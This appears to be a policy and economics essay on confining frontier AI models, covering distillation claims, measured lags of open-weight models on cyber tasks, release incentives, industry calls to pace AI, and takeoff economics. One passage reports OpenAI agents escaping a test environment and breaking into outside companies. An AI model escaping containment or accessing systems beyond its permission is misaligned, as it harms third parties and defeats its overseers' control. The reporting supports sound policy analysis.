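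*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot also said K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture. 佘, a Chinese commentator, lists several of K3's innovations, including a new procedure for adjusting the weights during training, and argues that Moonshot clearly didn't get these by distillation. This is a fair point, because a model's answers don't reveal its design. But a developer can train a model of its own design on another model's answers, so the argument doesn't establish where K3's training data came from.

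### How much distillation contributed

Anthropic said that the Chinese developers' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports the chip export controls that its account defends, so its claim needs outside confirmation. In July several researchers said there was a lack of evidence for the US claims about Moonshot's K3, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, outsiders cannot easily measure how much a model gains from distillation.

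Some of the dates in the government's account conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but they did not say so.

The autumn provided a rough natural experiment, because American companies had strengthened their defences. 佘 writes that for more than two months Chinese developers released only their faster, weaker models, and some observers concluded that they could not advance without distillation. In late October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad index of capabilities. So Moonshot could still make progress, but one model is weak evidence, and the company may have trained it partly on answers collected earlier.

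A model with 200 vetted customers is hard to distil because every account belongs to a known organisation. The protection is weaker when a developer restricts only certain capabilities. Anthropic's filters screen for distillation and block the most dangerous requests to Fable, but someone who evades detection can still use Fable's answers to train another model to code. Uren expects a model that improves at coding to improve at some security work too. Only a lockdown or a short customer list would keep distillers from accessing any of the model's capabilities.

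Neither would stop a developer from making the same advances independently. Governments can make that harder by withholding chips, but an American company cannot do so by refusing customers.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that did equally well on the same tests, and counting the time between the two releases.

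In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as analysing a compiled program, and on simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the main simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

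AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the open models seem to have caught up somewhat. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up for each one. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results are a better guide to how the models rank than to what any of them could do to a well-guarded company.

Other researchers have measured the lag differently:

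- Lyptus Research rated hacking tasks by how long they take a human, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months. Open models trail by about the same time, so they can handle tasks about half as long.
- Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a general index and has a separate index for cyber capabilities. In May, Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points on the general index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October figure for cyber appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
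- *How far behind is open-source AI?* and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, both use general indexes from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking task | Open models as a group | 5.7 months |
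| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities | Average for the best models since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, mid-2026 | General capabilities | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capabilities | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

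Much of the difference comes from the choice of test. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a general index, four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on its simulated attacks. A long attack requires a model to plan and recover from mistakes over many steps, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the task.

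The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December, Raschka put it 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and nobody had published a better open model.

Old benchmarks can also make the lag look shorter than it is. SemiAnalysis's *Are open models catching up* sorts benchmarks by era, because each suits the models of its time. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, a benchmark can't show which is ahead. Developers can also train their models on public test questions, or on very similar ones, which raises the models' scores more than their skill.

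The most serious problem for judging confinement is the starting date. Raschka counts from the day a closed model went on public sale, and notes that developers may have reached the same score earlier in private. Amazon's open-weight Ergo appeared on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5, whose score it matched. But vetted organisations had already been using Mythos Preview for 63 days when Fable 5 came out. If Mythos Preview and Fable 5 were equally capable, Ergo trailed Mythos Preview by 238 days, or nearly eight months.

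It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it was on cyber tasks, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026. On the index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. One strong release can move any of these figures by a month or more, so the small changes are weak evidence of a trend.

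Open models have fewer safeguards than the closed models they match. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Open models are also often cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

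### Whether open models have reached Mythos

Open models have very probably reached the level of April's Mythos Preview on general tests. Artificial Analysis scored the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and both Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. These scores don't compare Kimi directly with Mythos Preview, but Fable 5.1 is a later model of the same class as Mythos Preview.

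The evidence on hacking is conflicting. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned at the end of September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, rivalled Mythos in cyber abilities. This happened sooner than Anthropic had predicted in June, when it expected it to take six to twelve months.

Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is harder to interpret because the result depends on the starting date. Counting back from the estimate's publication gives mid-March to mid-April, and Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. But GLM-5.3 was already available in August, and counting back from then gives a date before Mythos Preview's release. So on Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 may be level with Mythos Preview or somewhat short of it.

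GLM-5.3 can do damage. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Working from a published fix is easier than discovering an unknown flaw.

AISI's simulated attacks would be a better test, since Mythos was the first model to complete them. In July, GLM-5.2 typically stalled at about step 11 of the main attack's 32 steps. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 next and said it could not predict from its results whether open models would match Mythos's jump.

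### The exclusive period

The lag overstates how long approved users have the capability to themselves, because they can't use a model until the developer has vetted them and they have set it up. The *exclusive period* is what remains:

exclusive period = lag − time taken to vet and equip users

If the lag is six months and vetting and preparation take two, approved users have the capability for four months before outsiders get it. With a lag of 64 days, which Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same two months would leave them about three days. If preparation takes longer than the lag, outsiders get the capability before the defenders do.

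A four-month lead leaves little time to fix software flaws. If a software maker takes the usual 90 days to fix one, its customers have about 30 days to install the patch before outsiders have an equivalent model. Overloaded open-source maintainers may need longer than 90 days.

The Firefox exploits also show that once a fix is public, outsiders need only a model good enough to work out the flaw from the fix. They may therefore be able to exploit fixed flaws months before they can find new ones.

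How long an organisation had exclusive access to Mythos's capabilities depended on when it joined. If GLM-5.3 did rival Mythos, the launch partners, who got access on 7 April, had at most 176 days before Anthropic's warning on 30 September, and the 150 organisations added on 2 June had at most 120. Both figures overstate the period, since GLM-5.3 was out by August. Organisations still waiting for approval had no exclusive period.

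Slow vetting uses up time that approved organizations would otherwise have before rivals catch up. Approving a power company a month sooner gives it as much extra time as keeping rivals a month further behind, and the developer has far more control over its own paperwork than over Chinese research. Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier uses up much less of the lag than the two weeks or more it takes to approve professional attackers.

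### Whether the lag will grow

Confinement could lengthen Chinese developers' lag by cutting off distillation, which would make them rely more on their own computing capacity. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the U.S. share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%.

These figures overstate the handicap, because Chinese developers also use computers abroad. According to Just Security, they have used foreign cloud services and carried training data to data centres in South-East Asia, and an American official said that DeepSeek had trained a model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

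Catching up also takes less computing than leading. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about a tenth as much computing to train its model, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If Moonshot relied on distilled answers, some of the saving came from work American companies had already paid for. The rest would come from better methods and published research, which confinement does not remove.

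Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback. Confinement would weaken this advantage, because a model with 200 customers receives much less feedback than one with millions. A developer that restricts its best model to prevent distillation would give up some of the data that could keep it ahead.

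Lambert also thinks the long-term lag depends more on economics than on ability. Chinese companies do not always publish their models' weights. Alibaba, for example, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025. If more Chinese companies decide they can earn more by selling access, the lag for open-weight models would grow even if their research kept pace. That would make it harder for criminals to get the best models, but presumably not for the Chinese government.

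Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a Mythos-level model on every desk. Uren may well be right over several years. Whether the exclusive period lasts two months or ten is a separate question that better measurements could help answer.

If blocking distillation matters, open models should fall further behind on confined skills, such as writing exploits, than on skills anyone can buy. In the autumn of 2026, they were roughly three to five months further behind on cyber tasks than on general ones. The gap was about as large in 2025, when AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months and Epoch measured a general lag of three months. So far there is no sign that confining Mythos has widened the gap, although the figures come from different tests and the confinement is recent.

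AISI's simulated attacks allow a cleaner comparison because Mythos completed them in April and later models can be given the same test. If an open-weight model completes them by early November, the lag on this test will be within the seven months that AISI measured in July. If none does until spring 2027, the lag will have grown to about a year.

A developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with a rival's answers and one without, to find out how much of that was due to distillation. Moonshot could settle much of the argument about Kimi K3 this way, but it would have to disclose its training data for anyone to believe the result.

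## Why developers and governments are pushed to widen access

The company or government that imposed a restriction can also decide to lift it. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for 63 days, and Lutnick's export controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic and Lutnick both had reasons for caution, but they also had to consider customers, investors and foreign rivals.

### Commitments that need customers

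Anthropic took in $33.2 billion over nine months and had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The commitments equal about 20 years of revenue at that rate. Mowshowitz (2026), who analyzes the company's October share registration in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

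Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its November share sale cover only about a quarter of its commitments. The rest has to come from customers, or from investors who expect customers. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic (2026)), for about $93.5 billion. At the end of the first day's trading it was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is roughly 40 times its annualized nine-month revenue, so shareholders are counting on enormous growth.

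The organisations on an approved list can't provide $33.2 billion in revenue in nine months. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos in June, so each would have had to spend an average of $166 million. Apple might spend that much, but a water utility would not.

Anthropic never depended on those 200, because it kept selling its older models to everyone. But it gave up the income it could have earned by selling its best model more widely while that model was new. New versions of Mythos came out in June, September and November, so a three-month hold can cover a version's whole time as the latest one. The price of a Mythos-class model also fell by more than two-thirds between April and November, so a developer has to sell over three times as much to earn the same amount.

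If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.2, its November model, it would have trailed OpenAI on the coding test FrontierSWE v2. Anthropic reports scores of 69.9% for Fable 5.2, 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Programmers choosing by that test would have gone to OpenAI. Anthropic would still have kept some programmers, because Opus 5.5 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on another coding test.

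### When a government could pay instead

Governments have supported narrow markets before, including the early one for supercomputers, but replacing Anthropic's revenue would cost a government about $44 billion a year. By comparison, the Pentagon's 2001 deal for satellite images of Afghanistan began with a payment of $1.9 million, which Anthropic now takes in about every 20 minutes. Anthropic's competitors would also expect similar support.

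A government might pay that in a lockdown if it regarded the model as a weapon and had a large enough weapons budget. Government contracts could more easily pay for a specialised version such as GPT-6 Cyber, because sales of the ordinary models already cover much of the cost of developing it.

Relying on one buyer is also risky for a developer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over limits on military use, and was moving to find other suppliers. Anthropic could withstand the dispute because it had many other customers.

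Officials have their own reasons to want AI sold widely. About 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and policymakers fear that China would take the lead if America slowed down alone. Allied governments also want access. When the Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos in June, its spokesman said the aim was to keep America "the global leader in AI" while protecting its security.

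### Two developers and a two-month review

Suppose developers A and B finish equally capable models on the same day, and officials want two months to test them. Each company can release its model immediately or hold it back, which means selling it only to approved sectors while everyone else uses older models. The payoffs below are made-up numbers representing profit.

- If both hold back, each earns 6.
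- If only one releases, it earns 11, and the other loses customers and earns 3.
- If both release, each earns 8, because the new models attract new customers.
- Each release also costs *both* companies 2, since misuse of either model brings lawsuits, stricter rules and public distrust for the whole industry.

After subtracting the cost of misuse, the results are:

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
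| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 9 |
| **A releases** | A gets 9, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B waits, A gets 9 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both release and get 4, although each would have got 6 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to everybody else, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with one of the models.

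A company always gains 3 by releasing early, so a penalty of more than 3 makes waiting the better choice. With that penalty, each company ends up with 6 instead of 4. A developer can therefore sincerely ask the government to restrict it, as long as the restriction also covers its rival.

A long lead helps less than a rule does. Suppose A finishes five months before B. B has nothing to release during the two-month review, so A no longer risks getting 1. But A can still get 9 instead of 6 by releasing immediately. It will wait only if it expects the review to be worth more than the 3 it gives up, perhaps because testers might catch a flaw that would otherwise lead to another shutdown like June's. If A's lead is only one month, B catches up halfway through the review and A faces the original dilemma again.

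Real developers face this choice every few months, so they have another way out: each can hold back for as long as the other does. The first to stop holding back gains 3 once but loses 2 on every later model, so it is worse off after two more models. The prospect of those losses won't deter a company that thinks the next few models will decide the race. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

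### How the two companies behaved in 2026

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic announced access for defenders within about a week of each other. In July, Fable returned and the government approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, again within about a week. The companies matched each other more on releases than on restrictions. Both companies' newest models were off the public market in late June, but the government had arranged that. Once it stopped objecting, both companies moved quickly to sell. This is roughly what the example predicts, although companies plan launches months ahead and each may have been keeping to its own schedule.

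Anthropic's decision in April looks more like the case of a developer with a long lead. It held Mythos Preview back, though no rule required it to, when it expected rivals to need at least six months to match the model. The companies' joint caution over cryptography in December was easier because neither had to give up a product.

### Customers who can go elsewhere

A customer who can't get one closed model can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code. Downloading an open-weight model is a bigger step, but afterwards no supplier can withdraw it.

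Many American companies have already taken that step with Chinese models. In April the chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, opened an investigation into this use with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the delivery company DoorDash in July (House Committee on Homeland Security (2026)). Airbnb's chief executive had said the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen (Washington Examiner, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026)). The chairs accepted that the models performed competitively, cost less and allowed more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

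The House chairmen's report followed on 20 November. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

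Companies were already choosing cheap models before access was confined. Airbnb's chief executive made his remark in October 2025, six months before Anthropic restricted Mythos. A company that picks a model because it is cheap would probably have picked it even if access had stayed open. The customers a developer stands to lose by confining its model are those who want the best model and will pay for it, and their most obvious substitute is a rival closed model.

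The June shutdown was a poor test of how fast such customers leave. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models were still available. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but the shutdown ended on that quarter's first day, and many other things could explain the slowdown. Still, Anthropic has warned investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

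### Developers who ask for a common rule

The best evidence that rivals might hold back together is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that AI company employees published on 28 July. It asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down if that became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026). The signatories, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere, said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone.

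A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but went only as far as saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

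Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. He noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

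There was still no law by the end of November. Amodei (2026) then outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

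Of these last two powers, the waiting period limits what a developer does with its own model but would not keep the model from customers. Only the power to block releases could enforce confinement. Amodei wants the use of that power to follow a "well-defined administrative process", which the June order did not have.

Other company leaders supported regulation that week, though not necessarily this plan. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact on human control of AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports these responses.

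David Sacks, who opposes the whole idea, asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). A fairly good answer is that a company that slows down alone gets the worst result in the table for the two-developer example. His later objection is harder to dismiss. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while a startup with a small custom model cannot.

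How many developers a law covers depends on where it sets the threshold. A bill that Sacks attributes to Anthropic would cover models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and he predicted that this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He has a point about any fixed threshold, since the supercomputer limit had to rise nearly a thousandfold in a decade to avoid covering ordinary machines. A threshold that moves with the frontier would spare most startups, but it would also exempt last year's dangerous models.

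Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts Anthropic for a different reason, because the company is winning the race it wants to slow. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but argues against letting the industry police itself. Anthropic's sacrifices have been modest so far. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, a 60- to 90-day delay could use up a developer's entire lead, and few would accept that unless a law also bound their rivals.

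### Whether the rule could hold without China

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to release while American developers wait, as B can while A waits in the example. Anthropic lists this among the risks to its business, since competitors in less regulated places could grow faster if Western rules tightened (Zhou 2026, in *The China Clause*).

Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills to tighten export controls. His argument is convincing for a delay of a few weeks. It is less convincing for the extra "year or two" he hoped in September to gain for safety research, because most estimates put Chinese models only months behind. Export controls would first have to widen that gap considerably.

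In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious. If the talks failed, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

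A rule about releases, unlike a rule about research, also becomes less useful once a Chinese company publishes an equivalent model, because American developers then lose sales by waiting and the public gains little protection. Congress could keep some of those sales at home by banning Chinese models from sensitive work, as the House chairs recommend, but it can't stop a bank in Brazil from downloading one. Cooperation with China has barely begun. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which would help the two governments respond to an accident but would not limit what either country's companies release.

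## What confinement would do to the speed of AI progress

A developer that holds a model back from customers can still use it to build the next one. Confinement may therefore slow the spread of AI through the economy without slowing AI progress. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and the main dispute is how quickly that would happen. Confinement's effect on takeoff depends on which sectors are approved, especially on whether AI research is one of them.

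### When only some tasks get the model

If only banks and power companies got the model, and nobody used it for AI research, the rest of the economy would limit the gains. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". For example, a hospital with instant, perfect diagnoses would still need nurses to wash and feed its patients.

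*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links. How much they hold back the economy depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how well more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At one or above, a huge amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

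Take an economy with 100 equally important tasks, each with the same number of workers, and an elasticity of 0.5. If x₁ is how much of the first task gets done, x₂ how much of the second, and so on, then:

output = 100 ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀₀)

At the start every x is 1, so output is also 1. AI then makes ten of the tasks effectively free, so x for those tasks can grow without limit and their 1/x terms shrink to zero. The other 90 terms still add up to 90, so output rises to 100/90, or about 1.11.

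If the workers who used to do the ten tasks move to the other 90, each of those tasks has 11% more workers and gets 11% more done. This raises output to 1.11 × 1.11, or 1.23, times its original level. For any share *s* of tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s) if the workers don't move and 1/(1−s)² if they do.

| Share of tasks AI makes free | Output if freed workers do nothing else | Output if they move to the other tasks |
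|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |

Most of the economic gain from automation comes after most tasks have already been automated. Automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it, even if no workers change jobs. A short list of approved sectors would therefore get much less than its proportional share of the gain AI could eventually bring to the economy.

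The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If 10% of tasks are free and workers don't move, output rises by about 5% at an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by 37% at 0.75. At 0.9 it more than doubles. At exactly 1, making a single task free gives infinite output, which is a good reason to think that the elasticity for a whole economy is below 1.

The example also assumes that the excluded sectors get no AI at all. In practice they would use older models or open-weight ones a few months behind, so they would lose only the difference between those and the best model. The gain is also a one-time rise in output, so it doesn't show how fast output grows afterwards.

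Jones and Tonetti estimated how much slower growth would have been if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept getting better machines for the tasks already automated. In their main estimate, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, where productivity means output that extra workers and equipment can't explain. A fixed list of approved sectors would impose a similar freeze on AI. The figure is rough because they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. It also falls to 57% if the elasticity is as low as 0.1.

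A permanent exclusion might also do little visible harm for a long time. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines keep improving at their historical pace, and growth is almost the same for the next 75 years whether or not people must always do 3% of the tasks. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if people must still do the 3%, it eventually falls to the rate at which they get better at those tasks. In a faster simulation, where machines everywhere improve as quickly as computers have, the two cases diverge before 2060.

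### When AI research is an approved sector

Developers have mostly exempted their own researchers from the limits they put on customers. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from a few per cent in January 2025 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). By August, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. About 30,000 AI agents were at work there at any one time (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

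These figures measure how much AI is used, and progress may speed up by much less. If the 26% of work took researchers no time and the elasticity were 0.5, research would be 35% faster by the formulas above, or 83% faster if the researchers moved to other tasks. Pistillo and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that internal AI was probably contributing. A doubling is a little above the range the formulas give, but more computing power could account for some of the speedup.

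Writing for Forethought, a research organisation, in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automated research could speed itself up even with a fixed supply of chips. Both also worked on Chan and colleagues' paper, which sets out the argument this way. Once AI can do the work of an expert researcher at today's running costs, a single developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. Some of these AI researchers would find ways to get more from the same chips. The chips could then run more or better AI researchers, who would find further improvements.

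Good ideas also get harder to find, so the pace of progress depends on which effect is stronger. Economists compare the two using a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. In the simplest version, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even with fully automated research. Progress continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

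Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 for three branches of AI research. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 12% faster at the low end of that range and 39% faster at the high end. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does now within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates are uncertain, and the condition that nothing else slows progress is hard to meet.

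Computing power is the most likely obstacle, because researchers have to test their ideas, and a new training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If useful experiments must grow along with the biggest models, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer experiments each year, however many AI researchers there are.

The dispute is largely about the elasticity in the weak-link formula, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that each accounts for half of what a developer spends on research. If thinking becomes free and the developer gets no more chips, the formula implies that research becomes twice as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and five times as fast at 0.7. At 1 or above, there is no limit to the speedup.

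Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. In their basic model they can, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of the best AI systems, the two were complements, which would probably prevent one. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between these results, and most of those years came before AI did much research.

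Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, is sceptical of an explosion in AI progress. It notes that, of the fields Epoch had studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year, which suggests that the progress depended on the experiments. The elasticity of substitution between workers and machines in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and Erdil and Barnett calculate that a similar figure for AI research would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. But manufacturing is a distant comparison, and they admit that they know of no good estimate for AI.

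They also pointed out that programmers had automated much of their work over the years without dramatic acceleration. That argument was stronger in early 2025 than it is now, given METR's estimate.

Other delays would remain even with plenty of chips. The longest training runs take three months or more. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. But Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. Removing those waits could make a session up to five times as fast, which gives companies a strong reason to take people out of the process.

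### Customers pay for the chips

Confinement could increase or reduce the supply of chips for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power needed to train models, run experiments and run AI systems that do research. The chips that serve customers could do any of these jobs instead, so a developer that closed its best model to the public could immediately give more of its chips to research. Confinement might therefore speed up takeoff for the first few months.

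After that, the developer would lack the revenue from those customers. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to improve mainly because companies keep adding computing power, and they think ordinary work will provide most of the income to pay for it. They estimate that research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity between 1988 and 2022. The United States also spends around 20 times as much on other labour as on researchers. Some economists think the 20% estimate is too low because new ideas benefit many people who never paid for them, but even a much higher figure would leave a large market outside research.

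Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that computing growth will stay on trend for the rest of the decade. Epoch lists a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most likely reasons growth might depart from that trend. Strict confinement would bring tight regulation and could easily change investor sentiment, since investors are counting on rapid sales growth.

Small changes in the growth rate compound. If a developer triples its computing power every year, it has 27 times as much after three years. If lost revenue limits it to doubling, it has eight times as much after three years and takes four years and nine months to reach 27 times. These rates are illustrative, but the resulting 21-month delay is far longer than any hold in 2026.

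The slowdown would be much smaller if only one developer confined its model, because its customers would pay a rival, and the rival would buy the chips instead. It would also be small under capability confinement, which leaves most of the market open. A government could prevent the slowdown entirely by replacing the lost income, but this would be very expensive.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, which would make takeoff "diffuse and salient", meaning spread across the economy and obvious to everyone. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 typical tasks of a medical scientist. The others involved tasks such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples.

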